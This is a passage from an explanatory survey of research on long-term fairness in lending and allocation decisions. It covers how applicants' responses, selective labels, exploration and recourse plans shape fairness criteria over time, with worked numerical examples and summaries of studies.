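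Base rates can change when people stop applying, even if nobody's ability to repay changes. In the original table, the bank refused 15 qualified people from A and nine from B. If they never applied again, A's base rate among applicants would fall from 50% to 41% and B's from 30% to 23%. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate a similar process, in which loan applicants give up after repeated unjust refusals and after seeing what happens to their peers.

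### When a fairer rule is also better for the bank

Many lenders treat fairness as a cost and look for the cheapest way to reach a given level of it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether that cost survives once the population has responded. They give fairness a weight λ between 0 and 1 and choose the rule that minimizes

(1 − λ) × (the lender's loss) + λ × (unfairness)

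On today's population, raising λ makes the rule fairer and never improves the lender's result. People's scores then change, and each rule is evaluated again on the population it has produced. A fairer rule *dominates* another if, after the scores change, it is at least as good for the lender and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of the two.

A fairer rule can come to dominate a profit-seeking one if people's responses add more to its earnings than it initially gave up. Suppose the profit-seeking rule earns 100 today and the fairer rule earns 97. After people respond, the profit-seeking rule still earns 100 and the fairer rule earns 103. The fairer rule has gained six, more than the three it gave up, so it dominates if it is still the fairer rule on the new population.

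A bank that plans ahead can gain by lending to people at or slightly below its break-even point. If that point is an 80% chance of repaying, a loan to someone with exactly that chance has an expected profit of zero today. If the bank refuses them, a loan next year will have an expected profit of zero too. If it accepts them, there is an 80% chance that they repay and their score rises. Suppose their chance of repaying is then 90%, which makes the next loan worth 0.5. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time. Accepting them today is therefore worth an expected 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 next year. Lending to people slightly below 80% loses a little now and is worth nearly as much later.

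The central theorem applies this reasoning to two ideas of fairness. *Rawlsian* fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, means improving the position of the worst-off group, while *egalitarian* fairness means closing the gap between groups. When the bank accepts 40% of A and 10% of B, the Rawlsian measure is B's refusal rate of 90%, which falls only if the bank accepts more people from B. The egalitarian measure is the 30-point gap in acceptance rates, which the bank can also reduce by refusing more people from A.

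Under Rawlsian fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that every rule that gives fairness less than some weight is dominated, provided that accepting disadvantaged people at the break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than refusing them would. If unfairness means only wrongful refusals, refusing someone must also harm their score no more than a default does. In these cases, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight has chosen badly even by its own standards. Under egalitarian fairness, the result also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other.

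They tested this on the same credit data, with 500,000 simulated applicants, of whom about 88% were white and 12% Black. A repaid loan earned the lender 1 and a default cost it 5. Default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. The results depended on how much repayment raised a score:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that were dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at the end of that range |
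|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | below about 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | 550 |

In the Rawlsian results, the profit-seeking cut-off for Black applicants was about 655, and the cut-off for white applicants hardly moved. Under egalitarian fairness with a 75-point gain, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and it did best when it gave fairness no weight.

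Valdrighi and colleagues look only one round ahead, and their comparison leaves out what the fairer rule costs in the first round. That cost is small near the bank's break-even point and grows as the cut-off falls. Their finding is compatible with the harm Liu and colleagues found, because the two concern different parts of the outcome curve. Lowering the cut-off slightly below break-even can help both the bank and borrowers, while forcing equal acceptance rates can push lending far past the point where borrowers gain.

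The 50-point penalty for refusal also favours lending. Liu and colleagues assumed that refusal leaves a credit score unchanged, so a borrower needed a 67% chance of repaying to gain from a loan. If refusal lowers the score by 50 points, anyone with more than about a 44% chance does better, on average, with a loan than without one. A modest change in the assumption about refusal therefore shifts the threshold for harmful lending by more than 20 percentage points.

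### Gains that come from people becoming less qualified

A lender's results can improve because borrowers are worse off. Suppose 100 people each have a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting both bad loans and wrongful refusals. If it refuses everyone, it makes 50 mistakes each year. If it accepts everyone, 50 people default, and their chance of repaying then falls to 10%. Next year the lender refuses those 50, wrongly in only five cases, and accepts the other 50, of whom 25 default. It makes 30 mistakes instead of 50, but no borrower is better off, and the share of people able to repay has fallen from 50% to 30%.

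Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in the credit data. In an extreme test, a default lowered a score by 150 points, while repayment never raised a score and refusal never lowered one. As the weight on fairness rose, more Black applicants got loans, and on average they became less able to repay. The lender's accuracy still improved, but its profit on the loans it made was never higher than under the profit-seeking rule.

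Using profit instead of accuracy does not remove the problem entirely. In the break-even example, the bank gains from accepting someone with an 80% chance of repaying as long as repayment raises their score at all. If repayment raised the score by only 10 points and default still lowered it by 150, that person would lose 22 points on average while the bank gained. The bank can refuse defaulters next time, so it avoids much of the loss that they bear.

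Fairness measures can mislead in the same way. A measure that counts wrongful refusals improves if refused people become unqualified, because refusing them is then no longer wrongful. A hospital that turned patients away until their disease was too advanced to treat would record fewer wrongful refusals. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore check what happens to people's qualifications as well as to fairness.

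### Which kind of feedback supports which view

These models' conclusions differ mainly because of their assumptions about what happens to people who repay, people who default, people the lender refuses, and people who give up. Each of the earlier views fits some of these assumptions better than others.

If people are about equally qualified next year whether or not the bank accepts them, a lending rule can do little to change base rates. The bank then has to choose between the criteria, much as it would in a single classification. The case for planning ahead and using rules that change how qualified people become is strongest if, in both groups, acceptance improves the prospects of people near the cut-off more than refusal does. Under the same condition, lending more to B narrows the gap between the groups.

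Even then, the gap may be too wide for any lending rule to close. With the leg-up figures in the earlier table, B's base rate would settle at 20% if the bank refused everyone and at 75% if it accepted everyone. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that, under either the leg-up or the lack-of-motivation effect, cut-offs can bring two groups to the same long-run base rate only if the ranges of long-run base rates they can reach overlap. If A's range were 80% to 95%, no cut-offs would equalise the two groups. Reform outside the algorithm is most useful in this situation, because raising any of B's transition probabilities, for example by supporting people after a refusal, always raises its long-run base rate.

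Extra stages become more valuable if loans to people near the cut-off harm them on average. Lending to all ten people in group B with a 50% chance of repaying lowers the group's average score by 3.75 points. If a second check could identify the five who would repay, lending only to them would raise the average by 3.75 points.

To tell these cases apart, a lender or regulator would need to follow people for several years and compare, within each group, the later ability to repay of applicants just above the cut-off and similar applicants just below it. Tracking borrowers who defaulted as a separate group would show whether a failed loan does lasting damage, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, or whether borrowers still come out ahead, as Zhang and colleagues' leg-up effect implies. The lender's error rate and profit would not be reliable substitutes, because either can improve while borrowers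 do worse. The base rate among current applicants would also be unreliable, because it misses people who have stopped applying. Comparing applicants near the cut-off also helps separate the effect of the rule from changes in the economy, which *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) lists as another reason the pool of loan applicants shifts.

In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages drift apart by chance and then come back together, while a very small advantage for one group can keep them apart permanently. The two cases could look alike early on, so one or two years of data may not be enough to tell whether a gap will last.

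Simulations cannot replace this kind of measurement. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating long-term fairness, describes its results as "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on how faithfully the model represents the world. For example, in one simulation in *Equal Improvability*, rejected people more than 0.8 units below the cut-off make no effort to improve, and several fairness criteria, including equal recourse, then widen the long-run gap. The same criteria might not widen it if real applicants that far below the cut-off do keep trying.

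## Whether decision-makers can know how people will respond

A bank that wants to raise group B's base rate has to predict how people in B will respond to a rule it has never used. Most results showing that conflicting fairness criteria can be met together over a sequence of decisions assume that the decision-maker already knows this.

| What the result assumes | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
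| The decision-maker knows how people respond | Somerstep and colleagues' algorithm, Penn and Patty's choice of stakes, the planned policies of Wen and colleagues and of Rateike and colleagues |
| It can adjust enough things separately for each group | Somerstep and colleagues (weights on many features), Penn and Patty (stakes and two acceptance probabilities) |
| People go on responding in the same way | Every result about a steady state, including Hu and Chen's |
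| Its decisions are a large part of what people respond to | Somerstep and colleagues, Penn and Patty, Rateike and colleagues |
| It learns who was qualified, even among people it rejected | Any method that measures base rates or error rates, including the calibrated scores behind Canetti and colleagues' deferrals |

Institutions can do the most about the second assumption, but the law may limit their options. Apart from any ban on unequal treatment, privacy laws can restrict access to data on group membership, as *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* notes.

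The fourth is easy to overlook because most of the models contain a single bank. When the lender in the four-feature example judged B on savings alone, people in B raised their savings by 1 and B's base rate reached 68%. Suppose this lender is one of five, applicants are equally likely to end up at any of them, and the other four ignore savings. The expected benefit of extra savings is then a fifth as large, so people raise them by only 0.2, and B's base rate reaches about 54%. A regulator could restore the effect by imposing the rule on every lender, as the hiring constraint in Hu and Chen's model applies to every firm.

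### Outcomes that only accepted people reveal

In the original table, the bank accepted 50 applicants from A and 30 from B, and 70% of each repaid. If it looks only at those 80 people, the groups seem equally likely to repay, although the base rates are 50% in A and 30% in B. Equal opportunity is even harder to check this way because everyone in the sample got a loan, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups whatever the bank does.

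In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove that satisfying equal base rates, equal accuracy or equal opportunity among accepted people does not guarantee satisfying the same criterion in the population. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not depend on repayment.

A bank can fill the hole in its records by predicting what the rejected people would have done. For base rates, the gap it then measures is

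estimated gap = true gap + r_A × ε_A − r_B × ε_B

where r is the share of a group that the bank rejects and ε is the amount by which the predictions overstate the rejected people's average chance of repaying. Suppose the bank predicts a 30% chance for everyone it rejected. That is right for A, where 15 of the 50 rejected people would repay, but too high for B, where only 9 of 70 would. B's estimated base rate is then 42% and the estimated gap is 8 points instead of 20. The bank would also put B's true positive rate at 50% when it is 70%, and might lend more to B to correct a gap that does not exist.

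The bank can be sure that the true gap in base rates is at most 5 points if it keeps both the estimated gap and the error term (12 points in this example) below 2.5 points. It cannot observe the error term, but it can estimate it from accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If it accepts one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each accepted applicant represents nine rejected ones. This method, called *inverse propensity weighting*, fails if the bank never accepts anyone of that kind and is unreliable if it rarely does.

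Valdrighi and colleagues built these conditions into a learning algorithm that penalizes a policy for a large estimated gap and for accepting people who look very different from those it rejects. They tested it on simulated borrowers with credit scores from 1 to 10. Scores rose by one after a repaid loan and fell by one after a default. The bank started with 1,000, and they aimed for a gap in true positive rates of at most 0.05.

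| Lending method | Gap in true positive rates | Bank's accumulated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three methods with a fairness requirement, measured on accepted people | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness requirement, every outcome known | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| New method | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| New method, with outright refusal of the least promising applicants | 0.05 | 1,326 |

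The three methods in the second row ended up like the profit-seeking one because the gap they measured was always zero. The new method was as fair as a lender that knew every outcome, but it gained about three fifths less than the profit-seeking bank. (The new method's gap is 0.05 in the paper's text but 0.03 in its table.)

The new method did less well in a simulation of places on a Brazilian exam preparation course, where the aim was equal pass rates. No method brought the gap in pass rates below 0.05. The new method and the one that knew every outcome both reached 0.12, against 0.15 for a method that ignored fairness. The selector had too little influence for better information to close the gap, because students' starting points and the yearly changes in their chances mattered more than who got a place.

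Missing outcomes also affect some groups more than others. Suppose the bank has made 400 loans to A and 25 to B, and 80% of each were repaid. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for A's repayment rate and about 16 for B's. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) attributes such differences in uncertainty to past exclusion and to feedback that comes only from accepted people, and finds in simulations that they can produce disparities between groups.

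### Learning by trying decisions out

A bank that has no repayment data on some kinds of applicant can lend to a few of them to find out whether they repay. Making some decisions partly to learn from the results is called *exploration*. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that, with selective labels, a policy must make some decisions at random to avoid making bias worse.

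The simplest plan is to explore first and then commit. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), a later version of Wen and colleagues' work, takes this approach, which it describes as naive. The bank starts with the cautious policy, which gives everyone an equal chance of a loan. Once it has learned how people's circumstances change, it switches to the best policy it can find on that evidence. Demographic parity is meant to hold, within a tolerance, throughout. If the tolerance is a gap of 10 points, however, the bank can be sure only of doing about as well as the best policy with a gap of 2.5 points.

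Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, let the decision-maker learn and improve continuously. Their algorithm divides time into K episodes of H rounds. Before each episode it estimates how good every possible decision would be, given all that has happened so far, and adds a bonus to decisions it has little experience of. The bonus makes it try them. Two totals measure how well it does:

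- *Regret* is the extra loss it has accumulated, compared with the best policy that meets the fairness requirement.
- *Distortion* is the amount by which its accumulated unfairness exceeds what the requirement allows.

Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each total grows no faster than H² × √(d³K), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, where d is the number of quantities needed to describe how the population changes. Because this limit grows with the square root of K, the limit on the average per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

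The guarantee is meaningful because the algorithm needs no simulator or advance knowledge of the dynamics. But an episode in the main experiment has 150 rounds, which would take twelve and a half years if each round were a month. The guarantee also limits only total unfairness, so some rounds can be much worse than others.

The proof also requires that the population's changes be linear in a known set of d features and not depend on the date, and that some policy meet the fairness requirement with a margin to spare. The paper's experiments met the linearity condition only approximately, using features that a neural network had estimated beforehand. The algorithm also has to observe the whole population in every round, including how many people in each group are qualified, which a lender with selective labels cannot observe.

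In simulations, decision-makers that optimized only for the present round drove the groups' qualification rates apart, even when they were penalized for unfairness. The learning algorithms gave up some immediate benefit and moved both groups toward high qualification rates.

Random decisions are open to objection because a bank that refuses an applicant by lot treats them differently from an identical applicant for no reason to do with either of them. An applicant who gets a loan so that the bank can gather information may also be worse off, as Liu and colleagues' model shows for people likely to default. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can truly validate their approach without using it on real populations, which may be ethically fraught, and that the losses to the people affected may be hard to justify. *Simulating Eutopia* makes a stronger objection, arguing that a lender could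 measure long-term harm to a protected group only by using rules it expected to fail, which would be unethical and would conflict with fair-lending regulations.

These objections are strongest against experiments on people with poor prospects. In the same model, people just below the bank's break-even point gain on average from a loan. If the bank lent to a random half of them, it would lose a little money, and no applicant's expected outcome would be worse than before. It would learn how people near the cut-off fare, but nothing about people far below it. The last row of the lending table suggests that learning about people near the cut-off may be enough, at least in a simulation. There, the method refused everyone it would have accepted with a probability below 25%, and still met the target.

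### When the model of people's responses is wrong

A rule can break its own fairness criterion even without strategic behaviour, because decisions change outcomes. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives the example of a lender that predicts from income alone whether applicants will become homeowners. Among low-income applicants, 30% would become homeowners without a loan and 81% with one. Before the lender uses the predictions, 30% of low-income applicants in each group get loans, and in each group about 55% of those with an unfavourable prediction do not become homeowners, so sufficiency holds. If loan officers then see the predictions and decide to help the poorer group by raising its low-income approval rate to 80%, the share who do not become homeowners falls to 29% in that group but stays at about 55% in the other, so sufficiency fails.

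A lender that claimed to have met sufficiency would be wrong, even though nobody is worse off and more people own homes. The predictions still satisfy demographic parity because they do not change. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining the criteria by the outcomes that would occur without the decision, since those stay the same when the lender's practice changes.

The error is more harmful when applicants adapt to the rule. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a firm that announces a cut-off for each group. People can then improve, which raises their score and makes them qualified, or manipulate, which raises only their score. Certain acceptance is worth 1, minus 0.3 for improving or 0.2 for manipulating. Someone far below the cut-off might have a 90% chance of acceptance after improving and a 40% chance after manipulating, so improving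 is worth 0.6 and manipulating 0.2. Someone just below the cut-off would get in either way, so manipulating is worth 0.8 and improving 0.7.

A firm that ignores these responses picks cut-offs that satisfy parity on current scores. To accept the same share of the disadvantaged group, B, as of the other group, A, it sets B's cut-off much lower, which puts more of B close enough to reach it by manipulation. Suppose 40% of each group clears the cut-offs when the firm announces them, and another 10% of A and 25% of B then raise their scores enough to clear them. The firm accepts 50% of A and 65% of B, violating parity.

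In simulations with credit data for Black and white borrowers, the firm that ignored borrowers' responses violated its fairness constraint in this way under both parity and equal opportunity. Fewer Black borrowers became qualified than if it had imposed no constraint. A firm that anticipated the responses set higher cut-offs, moved the cut-off for Black borrowers only modestly to achieve parity, and ended with more people qualified in both groups.

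So the firm needs a good response model, and the simulation shows how hard it is to build one. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh took their figures from published advice and studies, which put the gain from genuine improvement at 45 to 85 points of credit score and the gain from manipulation, such as paying to join a stranger's old credit account, at 7 to 45. On their simulated scale of 0 to 1, improvement adds between 0.45 and 0.85 for people who start unqualified. But American credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, so a gain of 65 points, the midpoint for improvement, is about 12% of the range, not 65%. If the simulation overstates the effect of improvement that much, real borrowers far below the cut-off would have much less reason to try to improve than simulated ones.

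A model of how people respond can also be accurate under the current policy but wrong under the next one. In *Simulating Eutopia*, each approval makes further applications from the same group more likely for a while, and wealthier groups apply more. The paper compares a lender that learns while treating application behavior as fixed with one that accounts for how its own policy changes that behavior. The table shows the results for three objectives, with the wealth gap measured between men and women.

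| Lender's objective | Applications treated as fixed: profit / wealth gap | Effect of policy included: profit / wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1.09 million / 3,138 | 7.50 million / 1,181 |
| Profit and equal true positive rates | 1.13 million / 3,155 | 7.44 million / 1,087 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 0.37 million / 745 | 4.91 million / 47 |

In the first two rows, the lender that treated applications as fixed ended up approving nearly everyone. In the third, it narrowed the gap on average, but women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. Results varied a lot between runs. The second lender, which included the effect of its policy, did not always succeed. When it aimed to raise the poorer group's wealth, it earned only 1.27 million and left a gap of 3,082.

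More data from the same policy would not correct the first lender's mistake. If a group stops applying after repeated refusals, the lender gets no more records from it, so the lender's records may show no difference between two policies that would affect that group very differently.

### Forecasting a policy's effect from past records

Between trusting a theoretical model and experimenting on people there is a third option, which is to work out from existing records what a proposed policy would do. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, set out when this is possible. Their case is an employment service that predicts who will be unemployed for a long time and uses the predictions to allocate places on training programmes. For each group, the forecast adds up, over every type of person and every programme,

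(past outcome for that type in that programme) × (share of the group that is of that type) × (chance that the new policy puts that type in that programme)

Records supply the first two factors, and the proposed policy supplies the third. The forecast is correct if four substantive conditions hold:

- The records contain everything that influenced both the past allocation and the outcome.
- The new policy makes no decision that nobody of that type has received before.
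- Programmes work as well after the change as before it.
- The mix of people who register as unemployed stays the same.

In a small invented example, 60% of women and 20% of men have caring duties, which raise the risk of long-term unemployment by 30 percentage points. A programme lowers the risk by 20 points and has room for about 40% of people. If places are filled at random, 56% of women and 44% of men become long-term unemployed. A policy like that of Flanders, which gives priority to people at high risk, gives every place to people with caring duties, and the rates become 52% and 48%. This narrows the gap from 12 points to 4. Austria proposed concentrating on people at medium risk instead. Because the risk score includes gender, women with caring duties and little education score too high to qualify under such a policy, while men in the same position qualify. About 29% of women and 56%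 of men then get places, and the gap grows to 17 points. Both policies use the same risk scores, so a fairness test of the scores would give the same result for both.

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, then applied the method to Swiss records of people who registered as unemployed in 2003. They estimated the effects of six programmes, and they simulated policies on 32,148 people. Under the actual allocation, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. The table shows the forecasts if the service gives priority to high-risk people and sends each to the best programme with a free place.

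| Risk scores | Gap with existing places | Gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Constrained to equal opportunity | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |

The constraint made women's scores more like men's, which understated women's risk, so fewer women got places on the best programmes. Vocational and computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points on average, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points.

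The conditions limit how well such forecasts can test the claims for sequences. Zezulka and Genin assume that the mix of applicants stays the same, which leaves out the feedback through which a policy is supposed to change base rates over many rounds. They justify this by the small number of unemployed people compared with workers, but it means the forecast describes one round, not a steady state. Because the method also bans unprecedented decisions, it cannot evaluate the proposals of Somerstep and colleagues or of Penn and Patty. No bank's records show how people in B behave when a lender judges them on savings alone or makes a loan worth more to them than to people in A.

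### The state of the evidence

The Swiss study is unusual in estimating the effects of decisions from what happened to real people. Most of the others take a snapshot of real data, such as the 2003 credit scores, the COMPAS records or a census file on incomes, and add invented rules for how people change. These rules differ on basic points. A default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points in Liu and colleagues' simulation, by one step out of ten in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, and not at all in Rateike and colleagues' simulation or in *Simulating Eutopia*. Many of these studies also use the same credit scores, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of studies with separate data.

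*Simulating Eutopia* explains that credit datasets come from a single acceptance policy and do not follow people through repeated applications, so these snapshots cannot be used to determine which rule is right.

There is some evidence about individual steps in how decisions affect people. Kidd, Carlin and Pot tested Coate and Loury's model on people in a laboratory. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's sources for their credit figures include a 2020 US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of loans designed to build a credit record. The American Bankers Association's journal called its results mixed. Neither study tested a fairness criterion over time. The studies that report several criteria holding together in the long run rely on proofs, worked examples and simulations, not field observations.

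Employment services may be a better source of evidence than banks on how people respond to decisions. The Swiss records follow everyone for 36 months, including people who got no programme, so selective labels are not a problem. Studies that Zezulka and Genin cite found that caseworkers' allocation of programmes in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany was already as good as random. Zezulka and Genin also suggest that services randomize part of the allocation under a new policy so that researchers can evaluate it afterwards. Where there are more eligible people than places, a lottery for some of the places takes nothing from anyone who was sure to get one, and the objection to deciding at random is much weaker than it is for a loan that may ruin the borrower.

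## Who bears the costs before the long-run result arrives

Even a bank that knew exactly how people respond to its decisions would need years to bring two groups to a state that meets all the criteria at once. During those years, some people do worse than they would under another rule. *Stepwise fairness* means meeting a criterion in every round of decisions, while *long-run fairness* means meeting it in the state the population settles into. A policy can achieve one without the other, so the bank may have to choose between them.

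In the model of Paaßen and colleagues, group B gets only about 31 places over the first six rounds if the institution always takes the top 50 scores, but 100 under demographic parity. The harm from parity comes early. In the first round, a few applicants from B displace higher scorers from A. A qualified applicant from B is then certain of a place, while one from A has only an 86% chance, so separation fails. An institution that had to meet separation in every round could not do this. That restriction would spare about ten applicants from A over the first three rounds, but B would lose about 69 places over six.

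### Constraining the present and the future together

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, trained a lending rule under both short-term and long-term fairness constraints. The short-term measure is the effect of group membership on a decision with the applicant's finances held fixed. The long-term measure is the effect of group membership on the last decision through the applicant's finances and the bank's earlier decisions. The method picks a rule, simulates how applicants' finances change under it, retrains on the simulated applicants, and repeats until the rule stops changing. It minimizes a weighted sum of inaccuracy and the two kinds of unfairness, so it trades them off and does not guarantee that either constraint is met.

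One test simulated 5,000 applicants over five rounds. Whatever the bank decided, finances improved by 1.0 each round in one group and by 0.2 in the other. Another started from 3,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and simulated four rounds. The three comparison rules treated all the rounds as one fixed dataset, and two of them had to meet an ordinary fairness criterion.

| Test and rule | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Long-term gap, first round | Long-term gap, last round |
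|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, comparison rules | 74–91% | 73–92% | 6–18 points | 34–48 points |
| Simulated loans, both constraints | 80% | 69% | 4 points | 0.2 points |
| Taiwan data, comparison rules | 82–83% | 81–84% | 1–4 points | 30–43 points |
| Taiwan data, both constraints | 65% | 69% | 6 points | 0.3 points |

The doubly constrained rule also kept the short-term gap at about one point or less in every round, but it made many more mistakes as a result. The accuracy figures do not distinguish refusals of people who would have repaid from loans to people who defaulted. In the simulated loans, the rule's accuracy fell over time, probably because one group's finances kept pulling ahead for reasons outside the bank's control. Accepting both groups equally then meant ignoring a growing difference in their ability to repay.

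Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, found a much smaller cost. In their loan simulation, credit scores change only when someone repays or defaults, so no outside factor drives the groups apart. The bank's policy gives each applicant a probability of approval. Before a decision takes effect, the method calculates the gap in true positive rates between groups over the latest 300 rounds. It reverses the decision if the approval probability was close to 50% and the opposite decision would shrink the gap.

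The method measures long-run fairness by the average number of points people's scores would have to move for the two groups' distributions to match. During training, it rewards the policy when this distance shrinks and the gap in true positive rates is at most 5 percentage points, and penalizes it when the distance grows and the gap is larger. If the short-term and long-term aims conflict, it does neither.

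Bringing the distributions together makes demographic parity easier to meet. Hu and colleagues prove that if the distributions are a distance d apart, and the probability of approval changes by at most l for each point of score, the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most l × d. With a distance of 5 points and a change of at most 1 percentage point per point of score, the gap is at most 5 percentage points. The result does not cover a sharp cut-off. If everyone in A scored 700 and everyone in B 699, a cut-off of 700 would accept all of A and none of B.

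In the simulation, this method kept the short-term gap below 0.1 while the distance between the groups' scores kept falling. The bank earned about as much as it did under a policy that ignored fairness. Another method built equal opportunity into the policy's long-term objective, but only by adding up short-term gaps. It also met the short-term target, but the distance between the groups' scores grew.

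Borderline applicants bear the burden of the correction. Each reversal depends on the applicant's group and on who applied recently, so two identical applicants could get different answers if they apply a month apart.

### The price of fairness in one round and over many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study how much profit a lender gives up if the groups' average scores must differ by at most α after the lender's decisions. They define the *price of fairness* as the largest share of its profit that the lender can lose to this requirement, over all possible populations.

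In a single round, a fairness limit can take away nearly all of the bank's profit. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 701 and is certain to repay, while everyone in group B has a score of 700 and a 50% chance of repaying. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 100, and a default does the reverse, so loans to B on average bring no profit and no improvement in scores. If the groups' average scores may differ by at most 10 points afterwards, the bank can lend to only 9% of A and loses 91% of its profit. Nobody in B is better off, and the whole loss falls on the bank and the people it refuses in A.

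Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can approach 100% as α shrinks, even when the groups are nearly identical. In the example, if 90% of each group shared a score too low for any loan, a limit of 1 point would still cost the bank 91% of its profit. These are worst cases, and no real credit score goes from a 50% chance of repayment to 100% within one point.

Jabbari and Wang propose that, over many rounds, the bank use the same policy for both groups and lend to everyone whose score a loan raises on average, including people on whom it expects to lose money at first. Suppose a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying loses the bank 0.5 a round, and after ten rounds the borrower always repays and earns it 1 a round. The bank has recovered its losses by round 15, and over a long enough period they become a negligible share of its profit. Jabbari and Wang call the early loss a down payment.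 They prove that the long-run price falls to zero in one version of the model, and to about the borrowers' chance of failing in the other.

The theorems need demanding assumptions. In the version where scores change after every loan, the chance that any eligible borrower fails must be at most

β/(N × the highest possible score)

where β is how far A leads in the part of its average score that comes from eligible people, and N is a large constant. With β = 10, a top score of 100 and N = 10, borrowers may fail at most 1% of the time. A loan that safe loses money only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns, so the theorem covers few of the risky loans that the word "investment" suggests. In the other version, each person's score changes only after many loans. If a repaid loan raises a score by 1 and a default lowers it by 2, a plan for 100 rounds needs about 70 loans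 per person in each round.

The simulation is better evidence for the investment policy than the proof is, although its population and their responses were invented. It followed a million people for 100 rounds, and one of the proof's conditions did not hold. The policy still narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximized immediate profit, and more than two policies that limited the gap in every round.

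Some people never benefit from the down payment. The bank does not lend to people whose scores a loan would lower on average, so their scores stay the same, and the theorem requires α, the allowed gap, to be large enough to leave them out. If such people made up 40% of B and had an average score of 30, they would contribute 12 points to B's average. With β = 10, α would then have to be at least 22 points out of 100. The requirement also concerns only averages, so it does not account for the harm to individual borrowers who default, which is severe in Liu and colleagues' model.

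### Asking rejected people to improve

An institution can keep its decision rule and help people meet it. A *recourse plan* tells a rejected person what to change to be accepted. *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (Gumucio and Zhang, 2026) extends this idea to a series of decisions with a system called SCARF. The classifier never uses group membership. A separate model gives each person a sequence of steps, and a shared budget limits the total effort over all people and rounds. Training aims to raise the number of favourable decisions, reduce the gap in acceptance rates between groups in each round, and bring the groups' features closer together over time.

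Gumucio and Zhang prove that spreading effort over time is never worse than saving it all for the last round, if effort within a round has diminishing returns and people who improve gain at least as much from later help. For example, if a round's gain is the square root of the effort, four units in one round bring a gain of 2, while one unit in each of four rounds brings a total of 4. However, the model counts a gain only in rounds when someone makes an effort, so it ignores benefits that continue after the help ends, which are the usual reason for helping people early.

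On simulated data, a classifier constrained to demographic parity had the smallest short-term gaps at the start, but its long-term gap grew quickly. SCARF's short-term gaps were slightly larger at first but nearly matched that classifier's by the end, and its long-term gap shrank over time. SCARF's decisions were correct 86% of the time, compared with 84% for a version of *Equal Improvability*. Results on data based on the Taiwanese customers were similar, and larger budgets reduced both kinds of gap.

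The plans shift much of the burden of the transition from the institution to the people it rejects, unless someone else pays for the training or advice. In the simulation, everyone completes every recommended step, but real people may be unable to. The standard may also change before a person completes their plan. Gumucio and Zhang avoid this problem by keeping the classifier fixed, and they cite work by Fonseca and colleagues showing that plans can become useless when the decision boundary shifts.

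### Comparing people with those who came before

A person treated worse during a transition may compare themselves with someone who applied last year. In *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021) use this comparison to define *fairness at the time of decision*, which requires each decision to be fair compared with every decision made up to that moment. If an employer must pay women and men the same average salary for a role, women's average in 2022 must be at least as high as men's in 2020. It can be higher, so salaries can rise over time.

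In the main version, a higher decision x is better for the person. For groups i and j, and any earlier or equal time t′,

x at time t for group i ≥ x at time t′ for group j − s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the difference the institution may leave between the groups. Within a group s is zero, so decisions for that group can never become less favourable.

A temporary measure is hard to end if later applicants may not face a stricter standard than earlier ones. Suppose a bank sets a credit score cut-off of 640 for group A and, to help group B catch up, 620 for B. The two cut-offs may differ by at most 20 points. Once the groups are equal, the bank wants a single cut-off of 640, but it cannot have one because future applicants from B would face a stricter standard than past ones. It can keep the two cut-offs indefinitely or lower A's to 620. The same objection applies when Coate and Loury's quota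 lapses and the employer returns to its old standard for B.

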